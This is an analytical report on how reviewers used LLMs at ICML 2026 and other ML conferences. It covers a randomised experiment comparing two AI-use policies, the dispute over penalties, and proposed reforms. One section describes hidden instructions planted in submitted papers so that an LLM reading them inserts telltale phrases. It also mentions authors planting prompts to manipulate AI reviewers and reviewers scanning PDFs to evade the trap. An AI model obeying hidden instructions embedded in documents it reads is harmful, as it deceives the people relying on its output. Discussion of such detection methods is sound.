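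ICLR let reviewers use LLMs if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result, so AI text in a review did not in itself break the rules. ICLR's results are therefore better compared with those under ICML's Policy B than Policy A, and the two figures are similar, at more than half and 63%.

The comparison is a weak test of whether workload explains AI use. ICLR reviewers had an average of five papers and two weeks to review them, a load that Bharath Hariharan, ICLR's senior programme chair, called "much higher than what has been done in the past". ICML reviewers had about the same number of papers and twice as long. If lack of time were the main reason for AI use, ICLR would probably have had clearly more of it, and apparently it did not. But ICML's reviews came a few months later, when LLMs were better and more people were used to them, and this could have cancelled out the effect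 of the longer deadline.

AI use in reviews appears to have grown quickly. Saha and colleagues cite an older study, which estimated that LLMs had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at four conferences, including ICLR 2024. The study measured the share of text rather than the share of reviews, so its numbers are not directly comparable with Pangram's, but some increase is hard to doubt.

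### From traces to reasons

The hidden phrases show that an LLM read the paper, and Pangram's label shows that the review's wording resembles an LLM's. Neither shows why the reviewer wanted help. Reviewers who have no time, are bored or are unsure of their English can all leave the same traces.

Reviewers who were caught had an average of 1.6 flagged reviews out of about five, and only a tenth had more than half of their reviews flagged. At first sight, this suggests that they wrote most of their reviews themselves and used an LLM for the last one or two, perhaps because the deadline was close or a paper was outside their field. That would fit the workload explanation well.

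But the same pattern could come from reviewers who used an LLM for every review. Suppose each of them reviewed five papers this way and the test had a 22% chance of catching each review. About 71% would be caught at least once. Those caught would have an average of 1.5 flagged reviews, and 10% would be flagged in more than half, almost exactly as at ICML. In trials, LLMs followed the instruction 80% of the time, but a 22% chance is plausible if most reviewers rewrote the LLM's output.

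ICML probably still has the records needed to distinguish between these possibilities. If the flagged reviews were mostly submitted shortly before the deadline, or were of papers that matched the reviewer's expertise poorly, that would suggest pressure of work. If they were spread evenly over the four weeks and over familiar and unfamiliar papers, habit or indifference would be more likely. The organisers have not published an analysis of either timing or expertise.

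## The randomised experiment on the two AI policies

ICML randomly assigned part of the 2026 reviewing to one of its two AI policies, so it could test whether AI use in reviewing changes which papers are accepted. ICML announced the randomisation in its policy, saying it would show whether reviewers under the two policies scored papers differently and provide evidence for future rules. The program chairs promised to compensate for any difference in scores.

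### What ICML randomised

ICML first randomised the 16,877 main-track papers whose authors had allowed Policy B. It switched a random 10% of them (1,686) to Policy A and left the other 15,191 under Policy B. Everyone who reviewed a switched paper worked under the ban on AI use. ICML could assign the papers left under Policy B to reviewers working under either policy, and Policy B reviewers wrote roughly six in ten of the reviews these papers received.

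ICML also randomly assigned 1,008 reviewers to Policy A and 912 to Policy B. All of them were willing to accept either policy, and all their assigned papers allowed Policy B. Kim and colleagues then compared the two groups within the 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each. Because both groups reviewed the same papers, differences in paper quality can't explain differences in the reviews.

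Randomising reviewers gives a cleaner comparison than switching papers to Policy A, because it changed only the rule. Switching a paper also changed its reviewers, since nobody who preferred Policy B could review it any more. But the randomisation covered only about a ninth of main-track reviewers, and Kim and colleagues warn that these may differ from the rest in field or seniority.

Area chairs could not see which policy applied to a paper or a reviewer, though some could presumably recognise AI-written prose.

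### Results

ICML accepted 27.0% of the switched papers and 26.5% of those left under Policy B, a difference of about eight papers among the 1,686. The average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on the six-point scale.

The table gives each difference as Policy B minus Policy A, with its 95% confidence interval. Kim and colleagues report all the intervals except the first three in the middle column, which are calculated from their group sizes, percentages and standard deviations.

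| Outcome | Between papers | Between reviewers of the same paper |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate, percentage points | −0.5 (−2.7 to 1.7) | Not applicable |
| Score, 1 to 6 | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.05) | 0.002 (−0.067 to 0.071) |
| Reviewer's confidence, 1 to 5 | −0.02 (−0.04 to 0.01) | 0.004 (−0.064 to 0.072) |
| Length of review, characters | 250 (204 to 296) | 199 (44 to 354) |
| Area chair's quality rating, standardised | 0.08 (0.05 to 0.12) | −0.007 (−0.112 to 0.097) |

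Only review length differed in both comparisons. Reviews were about 7% longer for papers left under Policy B, and about 5.5% longer when written by reviewers whom ICML had randomly assigned to Policy B.

Area chairs rated reviews slightly higher for papers left under Policy B, but in the comparison of reviewers their ratings did not differ. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the second comparison had ratings for only 560 papers and its interval includes a gain of 0.08. Reviewers who prefer Policy B may also write reviews that area chairs like, with or without AI. Switching a paper to Policy A removed those reviewers, but randomising reviewers did not.

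Length may also account for part of the gain. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) describes a randomised trial at NeurIPS 2022 in which evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that the researchers had padded without adding anything useful. At ICML, an extra 1,000 characters was associated with a rating 0.20 higher, and adjusting for length reduced the gain from 0.08 to 0.04. Area chairs may have been rewarding the extra words, so the ratings are weak evidence that Policy B improved reviewing.

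### Why the comparison understates the effect of AI use

Many reviewers did the same thing under both policies. Kim and colleagues ran the AI-text classifier Pangram on 500 reviews from each randomised group. It classed 48.2% of the reviews under Policy A (43.8% to 52.6%) and 35.4% of those under Policy B (31.2% to 39.6%) as human-written, a gap of 12.8 percentage points.

If the ban led no one to use AI who would otherwise have written without it, then under either policy 35.4% of the reviews would have been human-written and 51.8% would have shown signs of AI. The policy would have changed how the reviewer wrote only the remaining 12.8%.

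A sizeable effect of AI on individual reviews could therefore barely change the averages. If AI help raised the score by 0.4 points in every review where it was used, the average score under Policy B would be only 0.05 points higher, because the policy changed about one review in eight. The experiment could easily have missed a difference that small.

### Rescaling the result

The effect on the affected reviews can be estimated by reversing this calculation, a method economists call instrumental variables. It starts from the relation

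difference in average score = share of reviews changed × average effect on those reviews

The share is 0.128, and the interval for the difference in score runs from −0.067 to 0.071. Dividing both ends by 0.128 gives −0.52 to 0.55. So where the policy determined whether a review was human-written or AI-assisted, AI help may have had no effect on the score, or may have lowered or raised it by up to about half a point. Half a point is a large difference on this scale, where one point separates a weak reject (3) from a weak accept (4).

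Even this interval is too narrow, because it was calculated as if the gap were exactly 12.8 points. With sampling error alone, the gap could be anywhere from about 7 to 19 points. The interval would widen to about one point either way if the gap were 7 points, and shrink to less than 0.4 if it were 19.

The calculation also assumes that the policy affected scores only by changing whether Pangram would class a review as human-written or AI-assisted. This is doubtful, because a reviewer who asks an LLM to explain a proof may score the paper differently but still write the whole review themselves. In the July survey, the share of reviewers who reported some AI use was 69 percentage points higher under Policy B than under Policy A. If that gap held for the randomised reviewers, the effect of AI use of any kind would lie between about −0.1 and 0.1. But this narrower interval is optimistic, because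 Policy A reviewers probably under-reported their use and the survey included people who had chosen their policy.

Classifier errors also affect these estimates. If Pangram missed a quarter of the AI-assisted reviews in both groups and made no other errors, the true gap would be about 17 points and the interval would be roughly −0.4 to 0.4. If it missed a larger share in one group than in the other, the measured gap could be too large or too small. That could happen if Policy A reviewers who broke the ban took more trouble to disguise their AI use.

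Reviewers of the same paper can also read one another's reviews and revise their scores, which would make the two groups' scores more similar. This is probably a minor problem. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (Shah, Tabibian and colleagues, 2017) reports that reviewers at the 2016 NeurIPS conference, then called NIPS, changed their scores in only 1,193 of 12,154 reviews after the authors replied.

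A more basic limitation is that the estimate covers only reviewers who follow the rule on AI use, not those who use AI regardless, such as the people whose papers ICML rejected in March. Someone who breaks a ban by having an LLM write a whole review may well produce worse scores than someone who uses one openly and within limits.

The same rescaling also applies to the comparison of papers. Pangram classed 58.8% of the reviews of switched papers as human-written, 21.8 percentage points more than for papers left under Policy B. Dividing the score interval by 0.218 gives an effect of between about −0.1 and 0.2 points per review. This estimate is much more precise, but it also assumes that reviewers who preferred Policy B would have scored papers the same way as the people who replaced them.

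### Whether AI-assisted reviews changed decisions

ICML's choice of policy had little or no effect on the overall acceptance rate. The effect on a paper whose reviews all go from human-written to AI-assisted is much less certain. Rescaled by the same 21.8 points, the interval for that effect runs from a fall of about 12 points in the chance of acceptance to a rise of about 8.

Similar acceptance rates could also hide changes in which papers got in. Conference decisions are already noisy. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites a NeurIPS experiment in which one committee would have rejected about 57% of the papers that another accepted. If AI help made some reviewers too generous and others too harsh, ICML could have accepted different papers at the same rate. Kim and colleagues found no significant difference in the spread of paper scores, which makes large opposing effects less likely,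 but the spread could stay the same even if papers swapped scores.

Earlier studies without randomisation mostly found that AI-assisted reviews were more generous. *The AI Review Lottery* (2024) examined 28,028 reviews of 7,404 submissions to ICLR 2024. When an AI-assisted review and a human review gave the same paper different scores, the AI-assisted score was higher in 53.4% of pairs. The study also compared papers with similar topics and scores, only one of which had an AI-assisted review, and concluded that such reviews raised acceptance rates. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026), also based on ICLR, found that LLM-assisted reviewers scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than other reviewers did, and LLM-assisted papers 0.63 points higher.

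ICLR's scale runs to 10 and ICML's to 6, so those gaps would be about 0.14 and 0.35 points at ICML. Both fall inside the rescaled interval of −0.5 to 0.5. The 0.35-point gap falls outside the narrower interval from the comparison of papers, but it applies only to papers written with AI help. The ICML experiment therefore doesn't refute these studies. The studies' weakness is that their reviewers chose whether to use AI. If hurried or easy-going reviewers score generously and also like using LLMs, AI-assisted reviews will have higher scores even if using AI has no effect on scores.

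*Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) analyses reviews at ICLR and NeurIPS and reaches the opposite conclusion, that AI use does not significantly affect scores. But its evidence is that the number of topics mentioned in an LLM-assisted review, such as novelty or clarity, is only weakly related to the review's score. That doesn't compare assisted reviews with unassisted ones, so it adds little evidence on whether AI use affects scores.

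### What earlier studies show about load and compulsion

The experiment shows that the ban reduced AI use among reviewers with comparable workloads, but it can't show why reviewers used AI. Because ICML assigned the policies at random, the two groups should have had similar workloads and similar proportions of people who had to review. Any pressure from workload or mandatory reviewing would have affected both groups alike, so comparing them can't reveal its effect.

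No published study has randomly varied the reviewing load or the duty to review and then measured AI use. Several studies have compared groups of reviewers who differed in load or duty, but those groups also differed in many other ways.

The students in the ICML 2020 experiment by Stelmakh and colleagues had an average of 3.0 papers each to review, against 5.4 in the main pool. This lighter load may have helped them earn their higher ratings, as may selection and mentoring. The organisers had also assigned the students better-suited papers. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well a paper's text matches a reviewer's own work, the students averaged 0.88 and the main pool 0.77.

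The same study compared self-nominated reviewers in the main pool with those the organisers had invited. Both groups were normally limited to six papers. Area chairs rated the self-nominated reviewers' reviews slightly lower, at 2.02 compared with 2.11 on the three-point scale. Self-nominated reviewers also updated their reviews less often after the authors replied (34% compared with 47%). They were mostly more junior, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of willingness to review, but it does show that volunteers don't necessarily review better.

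Comparisons between reviewers recruited through their own submissions and invited reviewers often start with Shah and colleagues' data from 2016. The author-reviewers gave similar scores, but were less confident and took slightly less part in discussions. They also averaged 3.8 reviews each, against about 4.5 for invited reviewers. More importantly, nobody in the comparison was compelled to review, because the organisers had asked for volunteers to avoid "constraining unwilling authors".

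NeurIPS 2020 came closer when it required all authors, for the first time, to agree to review if asked (Synced, *AI Conference Global Hot*, 2020). An analysis summarised by Stelmakh and colleagues found that area chairs rated these authors' reviews only marginally below those of invited reviewers, and that first-time reviewers did better than experienced ones. This is some evidence that compelled reviewers don't do much worse work, but many of these authors would have agreed to review anyway. NeurIPS also introduced the requirement partly to spread the load, and any author who received fewer papers to review would have had an easier job.

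All of this predates ChatGPT. The closest evidence linking AI use to time pressure is an earlier estimate, cited in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, that LLM-modified text in conference reviews peaked near deadlines. That pattern could come from reviewers having too much to do or from reviewers putting off a job they don't care about.

### How to separate load from compulsion

ICML could use its existing records to compare AI use among reviewers just below and just above the threshold in its four-paper rule. This would be a rough test of whether requiring people to review affects their AI use. The groups would be small, though, and people who submit four papers may be busier or keener on AI than people who submit three.

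According to Zhong, ACL Rolling Review relaxed its reviewing mandate in July 2025 by letting qualified authors request an exemption if they lacked the relevant expertise. Researchers could also compare AI use before and after this change, but the papers and the available LLMs changed between cycles too, and the exemption removes badly matched reviewers as well as reluctant ones.

A randomised experiment would avoid most of these problems. Suppose ICML put all participants under Policy A and randomly divided them into three groups. The first would have to review five papers each, as now, and the second only three. The third would also be assigned five, but could decline without penalty to their own papers. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of workload.

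The effect of compulsion is harder to work out, because people who accept the exemption write no reviews. Suppose half of the reviews in the first group show signs of AI. In the third group, 20% of people accept the exemption, and 45% of the reviews by those who stay show signs of AI. If those who stayed would have behaved the same without a choice, people like them make up 80% of the first group and account for 36 of its 50 percentage points. The other 20% account for the remaining 14, so 70% of these reluctant reviewers' reviews show signs of AI. But having a choice might itself make people more conscientious, in which case part of the difference between the groups would come from the choice rather than from who stayed.

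The organisers would have to measure AI use the same way in every group. Pangram makes errors, but it could still be used to compare the groups if it made them equally often in each. A conference-run LLM that logs its use, as in a NeurIPS trial with consenting reviewers, would give a better record, though reviewers breaking a ban would be unlikely to use it. The organisers would also have to count missing reviews, since overloaded reviewers may submit nothing instead of turning to AI.

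ICML is large enough to do this. An 80% chance of detecting a drop in AI use from 50% to 45% would require about 1,600 reviewers per group, counting one review from each. If a fifth of reviewers declined the exemption, ICML would have to offer it to 2,000 to keep 1,600 in the third group. Together, the exemptions and the lighter loads would leave about 5,200 reviews for others to write, nearly 6% of the main-track total. ICML would have to recruit roughly 1,000 extra reviewers to write them, without giving the first group more papers.

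## The dispute over the penalty and the fixes commentators proposed

The argument over the March rejections has mostly been about who was responsible and what was fair. The causes of the AI use remain unsettled, and commentators propose very different remedies because they disagree about what went wrong.

### Whether to blame the reviewers or the system

The organisers, Agarwal and colleagues, defend the penalty by stressing that everyone under Policy A had agreed to it. They also argue that in a field changing this fast, "the thing we must protect most actively is our trust in each other". On 26 March they thanked the reviewers who had written to admit the violation and accept the outcome, but did not say how many had done so.

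Ben Recht, writing in Theory of Computing Report, thinks the process was already meaningless. In Recht's view, ICML approves a fifth to a quarter of submissions as fit to go on a CV, and every attempt to fix the process creates more work, which people then hand to LLMs. Recht calls for a "dramatic teardown" but offers no plan for one. Recht also wrongly puts the number of submissions at over 33,000 and says that ICML rejected every paper by a caught reviewer, when ICML rejected only those on which that person was the named reviewer. These errors exaggerate the penalty but don't affect the main argument.

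Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, made a milder version of the argument in July, when NeurIPS was also using hidden prompts. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), she calls reviewers "the visible point of failure" and says that catching them doesn't solve the bigger problems of peer review. Verma adds that early-career reviewers are unpaid and already overburdened, which makes it tempting to automate the work.

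Both sides can be right, because a reviewer can be overloaded and also have broken a promise. Most reviewers who expected to need AI help could have asked for Policy B. But reviewers chose a policy before they knew which papers they would get or how busy February would be, and some had to accept Policy A because a co-author wanted it.

Atito's remark about visibility fits the numbers. If the violation rate in Kim and colleagues' July survey held for everyone under Policy A, about 2,500 people broke the ban, five times as many as ICML caught. The gap is a reason to doubt that the penalty solved the problem, though it doesn't excuse the people who were penalized.

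### Whether co-authors should lose a paper

The penalty also affected co-authors who had kept their promises. ICML had about three distinct authors for every submission, and many people were on several papers, so the average paper had more than three authors. If the 497 rejected papers were typical, there were at least 1,000 cases of a co-author losing a submission. At the usual acceptance rate, about 130 of the papers would have been accepted.

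Zhong gives the best argument for punishing papers anyway, which is that people required to review care most about their own submissions, so a penalty that doesn't affect those submissions gives the conference little leverage. CVPR 2025, a computer vision conference, had already rejected 19 papers it would otherwise have accepted, because reviewers among their authors had abandoned their reviewing or written extremely poor reviews, some with LLMs. ICLR also reserves the right to reject all of a reviewer's papers if the reviewer misreports AI use.

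A second argument is that shared penalties make co-authors supervise one another. Agarwal and colleagues relied on this when they held group leaders responsible for every submission that carries their name. The argument makes some sense for papers, which every co-author can read before submission, but much less for reviews, which are confidential. A professor can remind a student of the rules but can't properly ask to see the student's reviews. Co-authors can choose whom to name as their reviewer, unless only one of them is qualified.

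ICML could have punished the reviewers alone, for example by barring them from submitting the following year. But a reviewer's good paper would have stayed under review, and the ban would still have inconvenienced future collaborators or led them to leave the reviewer's name off a paper. Zhong prefers penalties of varying severity, comparing desk rejection to a felony charge in a system with no misdemeanours. A smaller penalty would be fairer to co-authors, and organisers could use it more often.

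On balance, the penalty is easier to defend as a deterrent than as a fair punishment for everyone it affected, because most co-authors probably had very little influence over the reviewer.

### Hidden prompts at ICML and NeurIPS

NeurIPS 2026 barred reviewers from uploading submissions to chatbots, saying this breaches confidentiality, but let them use chatbots for background research. To enforce the rule, its organisers hid instructions in the papers, as ICML had done. Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair and a co-inventor of the method, told The Transmitter that he had shared it with the NeurIPS organisers.

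Reviewers who noticed the instructions complained on social media. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, wrote that a trap presuming bad faith "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". Auer would rather discuss how reviewers should use AI than prohibit it. Atito found the same prompt in all four papers assigned to her and in the organisers' version of her own submission. She called the method a "poor mechanism".

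Shah replied that hidden prompts are "viable and feasible" and that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" for them at ICML, because they were tired of reviewers pasting in AI-generated text without effort. This is an organiser's impression of the reaction. It may well be accurate, but no published survey has asked reviewers about the method. In *What the ICML 2026 Communications Chairs Were Up To*, Kamath, Gorman and Emerson acknowledge that not everyone will agree with every decision and mention that ICML responded only on social media to reactions to the prompts.

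The objection that hidden prompts show bad faith toward reviewers is probably the weaker one. Universities check essays for plagiarism without accusing each student, and a reviewer who follows the rules loses nothing if the PDF contains an invisible sentence. The risk to authors is more serious. Auer was reviewing eight papers and sometimes converts PDFs to Word, which makes some of the hidden text visible. When he found a prompt in the first paper, he assumed that its authors were trying to manipulate an AI reviewer, as some authors have done, and recommended rejection. He withdrew the accusation only after he found a prompt in a second paper and read about the prompts on Reddit.

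Other reviewers may have marked papers down without telling anyone. The NeurIPS committee said it was asking every reviewer who noticed a prompt not to penalise the paper, but this helps only if the reviewer reports the prompt. The organisers could have warned all reviewers at the start, but they told The Transmitter that they could not discuss the prompts in detail "without eroding the effectiveness of this intervention". They may have been too cautious, since ICML's method was public for almost the whole reviewing period and still caught 506 people.

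ICML used random phrases, but The Transmitter quotes phrases from NeurIPS that include "The claims of the paper", which an honest reviewer could easily write. If NeurIPS used the same few phrases in many papers, ICML's very low error rate would not apply to NeurIPS, and a reviewer who had seen the phrases online could delete them. NeurIPS may have had further checks that it didn't disclose.

Hidden prompts therefore seem fair if organisers tell reviewers that the prompts exist, use unusual phrases and have a person check each match. But they may not stay useful for long. Recht expects reviewers to start scanning PDFs for hidden text before uploading them, and Zhong expects the method to catch fewer people as more reviewers hear about it.

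### Fewer papers per reviewer

Many respondents to the July survey asked for fewer papers per reviewer, which is the simplest remedy for overload. Without thousands more reviewers, ICML could do this only by collecting fewer reviews per paper. If it had collected three per main-track paper instead of 3.8, the average load would have dropped from 5.2 reviews to 4.1.

The cost is noisier decisions, and a simulation of conference reviewing gives an idea of how much noisier. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, fitted a statistical model to two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. In the model, each paper has a true quality, meaning whatever all readers' judgments of it have in common, and each review equals that quality plus random noise. If quality has a variance of 1, the noise in a single review has a variance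 of 2.45. With n reviews, the correlation between the average score and true quality is

1 / √(1 + 2.45/n)

This gives 0.78 for 3.8 reviews and 0.74 for three, a fairly small loss. A bigger practical drawback is that if only three reviewers were assigned and one did not submit a review, the paper would fall below ICML's minimum.

### Early rejection

Area chairs could reduce the load much further by rejecting about half of their papers before reviewers see them. At ICML 2026, this would have avoided about 45,000 reviews and cut the average load to 2.6 per reviewer. Lei Mao, the area chair who wrote *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, recommended accepting one of 16 papers, so reviewers spent most of their time on papers that Mao did not recommend.

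But area chairs would have to read about fourteen papers closely enough to reject seven of them, and Mao already found the work hard. In the model, if an area chair's first look were as reliable as one full review, rejecting the lower half would throw out about 22% of the papers that belong in the top quarter. The model's version of today's system already rejects 37% of those papers, including some of the same ones, so the added loss would be smaller than 22%. Still, a hurried look is probably less reliable than a full review, and rejected authors would get almost no explanation.

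Arbuzov and colleagues propose a more elaborate version, in which many people take a quick look at each paper. An optional AI check first screens out 200 of every 1,000 submissions for poor writing or basic errors of reasoning. An LLM then drafts a short summary of each remaining paper, and the authors correct it. One author from each submission ranks sets of ten summaries from best to worst, so that twenty people judge every paper. The top 300 papers then get three full reviews each, and the conference accepts 245.

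By the paper's working estimates, a sort takes about an hour and a full review takes two, so the scheme needs 3.4 hours of reading per submission instead of six. It also selects better in the simulation, accepting 95.5% of papers ranked between the top 3% and the top 10% in true quality, compared with 74% under the present system. The advantage shrinks if people judge summaries badly, but the scheme still accepts 85.8% of these papers when a sort is three times as noisy as a full review.

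These results depend on untested assumptions, above all that a summary shows a paper's quality nearly as well as the paper does. The 3.4 hours leave out the half hour that authors spend correcting each summary. Seventy percent of submissions would get no written review, only a report from the AI check and, if they passed it, their average place in the sorts.

The scheme addresses overload by tightening the reviewing requirement. Every submission would have to provide a reader, even if none of its authors had ever published, whereas ICML exempts such papers. The scheme could also make AI use harder to detect. A reluctant reader could paste ten summaries into an LLM and copy its ranking, leaving no prose to check with the hidden-phrase test or an AI-text classifier. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest comparing each reader's rankings with the consensus to catch collusion, but this might miss LLM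 use because an LLM's ranking could be quite close to the consensus.

### Submission fees

A submission fee is meant to reduce the number of submissions, on the theory that authors send in weak papers because submitting is free. Fourie (2026) found in *The Price of Submission* that 113 of 500 economics journals (22.6%) charged a fee. The share was 68% among the 50 highest-ranked journals and 2% among the 50 lowest-ranked.

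Fees are workable, but they may not reduce reviewing much, because authors can submit a rejected paper elsewhere. In Fourie's model, a fee reduces the total demand for referees only if authors give up, try fewer journals or switch to journals that ask for fewer reports. The same applies to machine learning, where a fee at ICML alone might lead authors to submit to NeurIPS instead.

Fourie also finds that waiting partly substitutes for a fee, because a slow journal discourages speculative submissions. ICML decides on papers in about three months, so it would presumably need a higher fee than a slower venue for the same effect. Zhong objects that a low fee deters nobody and a high one excludes researchers without well-funded institutions. IJCAI-ECAI 2026, a general AI conference, charged $100 for each paper after an author's first, which spares people with a single submission.

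Even a fee that halved ICML's submissions might reduce the average reviewer's load by only about a quarter, because under mandatory reviewing, each paper not submitted can also mean one fewer reviewer.

### Pay and credit for reviewing

Paying reviewers would do more to overcome their reluctance than to reduce their workload. At an illustrative rate of $100 per review, reviewing for ICML's main track would have cost about $9.1 million, or $380 per submission. The conference could raise that money through fees, but these would have the problems just described.

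A flat payment might also encourage AI use, because a reviewer who lets an LLM write the review earns the same money in much less time. To discourage this, a conference would have to pay more for careful reviews, and someone would have to judge which ones were careful.

Zhong proposes credit instead of money, in the form of "OpenReview Points", named after the website that many conferences use for reviewing. A researcher might earn one point for an ordinary review, two for an emergency review and three more for recognition as an outstanding reviewer. The points would buy privileges:

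| Use | Zhong's example price in points | Batches of 5.2 ordinary reviews needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Opting out of an assigned reviewing duty | 5 | 1.0 |
| Freeing a co-author from the duty to review | 10 | 1.9 |
| Refundable deposit for one submission | 10 | 1.9 |
| An extra expert reviewer for a disputed paper | 50 | 9.6 |
| Free registration | 100 | 19.2 |

The deposit would discourage authors from submitting papers that aren't ready. They would get it back if the paper were accepted or counted as a fair attempt, and lose it if, for example, all the reviewers gave low scores. Zhong points out that committees in the NeurIPS experiments agreed most on clear rejections, so such scores are a fairly reliable basis for a penalty. Newcomers would start with some points and face lighter penalties at first.

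Zhong stresses that the point values are hypothetical, and they would need work. If the five-point opt-out covered a whole batch, an ordinary reviewer could serve one year and skip the next, and a conference where everyone did that would lose half its reviewers. An ordinary reviewer would need about 19 batches to earn free registration, which ICML now gives to a quarter of reviewers every year. A professor with six submissions would have to deposit 60 points.

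Points could also tempt people to review in bulk with an LLM. Zhong would limit how many reviews earn points and forbid people to sell points or give them away. Reviewers would also lose points when the area chair and nearly all the other reviewers of a paper agree that their review is poor, though they could appeal. The scheme needs administration and works best if several conferences recognise the same points. Zhong suggests starting with rewards that conferences already give, such as free registration, and comparing the results with earlier years. This would be easy to try, and it might show whether credit makes people review more carefully before any conference lets them use that credit to avoid reviewing.

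### Loosening the mandate

Zhong's points system is partly a way to loosen mandatory reviewing without abandoning it. Zhong doubts that people who would give up a lot to avoid reviewing write good reviews when forced. Zhong would rather excuse them and use their points to reward more willing reviewers, who might include researchers with no paper under review, whom a mandate does not cover.

If 10% of ICML's main-track reviewers had opted out and nobody had replaced them, the others would have averaged 5.8 reviews instead of 5.2. Conferences could probably manage that, but ending the mandate would be much harder because the average load might more than double. Loosening the rule is therefore a reasonable way to deal with reluctant reviewers if few people leave or those who leave are the worst reviewers. If busy but careful reviewers leave first, loosening the rule could increase the workload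 and lower quality.

### Bans for poor reviewers

*Both sides of LLM peer review at ICML 2026*, by one of the conference's top-rated reviewers, argues that rules about AI address the wrong problem. The writer reviewed under Policy B and used an LLM to check whether the results compared in papers were comparable, which exposed several unfair comparisons. The writer also received a review that gave the lowest possible score with the highest confidence and listed more than twenty weaknesses, some false and many too vague to refute.

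The writer suspects that an LLM helped write the review but has no proof, and thinks it hardly matters. In the writer's view, LLMs make careful reviewers somewhat better and careless or hostile ones much worse. The writer therefore argues that area chairs should discount such reviews and that conferences should demote or disqualify people who keep writing them, with or without AI.

This proposal addresses carelessness directly and would spare an honest reviewer who had only polished a few sentences with AI. But it needs a reliable way to recognise bad reviews, and authors are poor judges of reviews that led to their papers' rejection. Area chairs' preference for longer reviews doesn't help either, because a bad review can also be long, such as one that lists twenty weaknesses. Conferences would also have to keep records from year to year.

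Removing the worst 5% of ICML's main-track reviewers would leave others with about 4,500 more reviews to write, assuming those removed had the usual load. That may be worth it, since the reviews being replaced were probably of little use. But disqualification would not deter people who review only because they have to, unless it also penalized them as authors.

### Answering for each judgment

Some commentators accepted that reviewers will use AI and proposed ways to keep a person responsible for the review's conclusions. A conference could ask reviewers to declare whether an LLM had corrected their grammar, explained the paper, suggested flaws or judged its merit, and to keep a record of the heavier uses. Area chairs would then know which criticisms to question.

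Disclosure would help reviewers who are unsure what the rules allow, and it would take them only a few minutes. It would not reduce workload, though, and it relies on honesty from reviewers who may have reason to hide their AI use. If admitting heavy AI use brings a penalty, those who delegated most will be the least likely to report it, but without a penalty, reviewers may come to see the disclosure form as permission.

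*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) proposes limiting the weight of any single judgment before it can influence the decision. It assumes that reviewing will always involve uncertainty and doubts that conferences can expand expertise, scrutiny and incentives as fast as submissions grow.

Suppose four reviewers give a paper scores of 4, 4, 4 and 1, and the last review is careless machine-written text. The average is 3.25, closer to a weak reject than a weak accept. The median is 4, so using it would remove the bad review's influence without anyone having to prove that a machine wrote it. But if the fourth reviewer was the only one to notice that the main proof fails, the median would hide that flaw, and an area chair would still have to read the review to find it.

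## New limits that tie submissions to reviewing capacity

ICML announced new reviewing policies for 2027 with its call for papers. Authors must register abstracts by 14 January 2027 and submit full papers by 22 January, so nobody can measure the policies' effect before the spring. Four other venues set limits for cycles that began earlier: ICLR, CVPR, ACL Rolling Review (which handles submissions for several language-processing conferences), and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR, a journal that accepts submissions year-round).

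| Venue | Date | Most papers per author | Papers with no qualified reviewer among the authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMLR | Announced 17 June 2026 | 2 a year if written alone, 9 with nine authors; double for reviewers and editors | No separate limit |
| ACL Rolling Review | Announced 11 September 2026, first deadline 12 October | 20 per cycle, 5 as first author | Outside sponsor or lottery |
| ICLR 2027 | Abstracts due 18 September 2026 | 20 | One per author |
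| CVPR 2027 | Abstracts due 10 November 2026 | 25, as in 2026 | One per author |

Caps on submissions are older than these rules. *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?* (Shah, 2026) lists several, including a limit of 25 papers per author at ICCV 2025. Since September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health has accepted at most six grant applications a year from each lead researcher. In 2026, all four venues in the table also made their limits depend partly on whether authors could review or did review.

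TMLR cited rapid growth in submissions as a reason for its limit, and CVPR wrote that growth had "begun to strain the review system". ACL Rolling Review cited both growth and spam, and ICLR cited papers made with AI. None of the four gave ICML's 497 rejections as a reason. Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair in 2026, is also an editor-in-chief of TMLR and devised the formula behind its quota, but the formula deals with volume, not how reviewers behave.

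Two of the venues connect submission volume with careless reviewing. ICLR called reviewers delegating their work to AI "a closely related challenge" and promised a separate post about it. CVPR's grounds for desk rejection include both exceeding the quota and "highly irresponsible reviewing", such as uploading a submission to an outside LLM.

### Why papers without a reviewer matter

Under ICML's 2026 mandate, a paper with no qualified author supplied no reviewer but still received a full set of reviews. ICLR compared its 2026 author lists with its list of reviewers and chairs and found that about 20% of submissions had no author who could review. In language processing, ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) reports that 38% of the roughly 17,000 submissions in May 2026 came from authors with no available publication record.

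Papers that supply no reviewers raise the load on everyone else. If each paper needs 3.8 reviews and supplies half a reviewer, as in the earlier estimate for ICML, the average load levels off at 7.6 reviews per reviewer as submissions grow. That rises to 9.5 if 20% of papers supply no reviewers, and to 12.3 if 38% supply none.

ICLR's organisers, too, attribute the shortage of reviewers to a field growing so quickly that newcomers outnumber experts. They add that AI systems can now generate "paper-shaped objects" for people who cannot check the claims in them, and that competition for jobs pushes established researchers to use the same tools to submit more. A cap on prolific authors can therefore address only part of the problem.

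### One paper for newcomers at ICLR and CVPR

ICLR 2027 and CVPR 2027 each allow an author at most one submission that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. Someone who isn't qualified to review can still submit several papers if all but one of them have a qualified co-author.

The two conferences have looser qualification requirements than ICML, which asks for two papers as a primary author. At CVPR, one accepted main-track paper or full journal article at a listed venue is enough, in any author position. CVPR counts only publications in the author's OpenReview profile, not those in other records such as Google Scholar. The looser requirements let more groups submit freely, but some of the people who meet them will have little experience of judging papers.

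Three newcomers who have written three papers together may submit only one paper if all their names are on each, but they may submit all three if each paper lists a different one of them as its sole author. The rule therefore gives them a reason to leave off people who did some of the work. They could also avoid the limit by adding one qualified co-author to all three papers.

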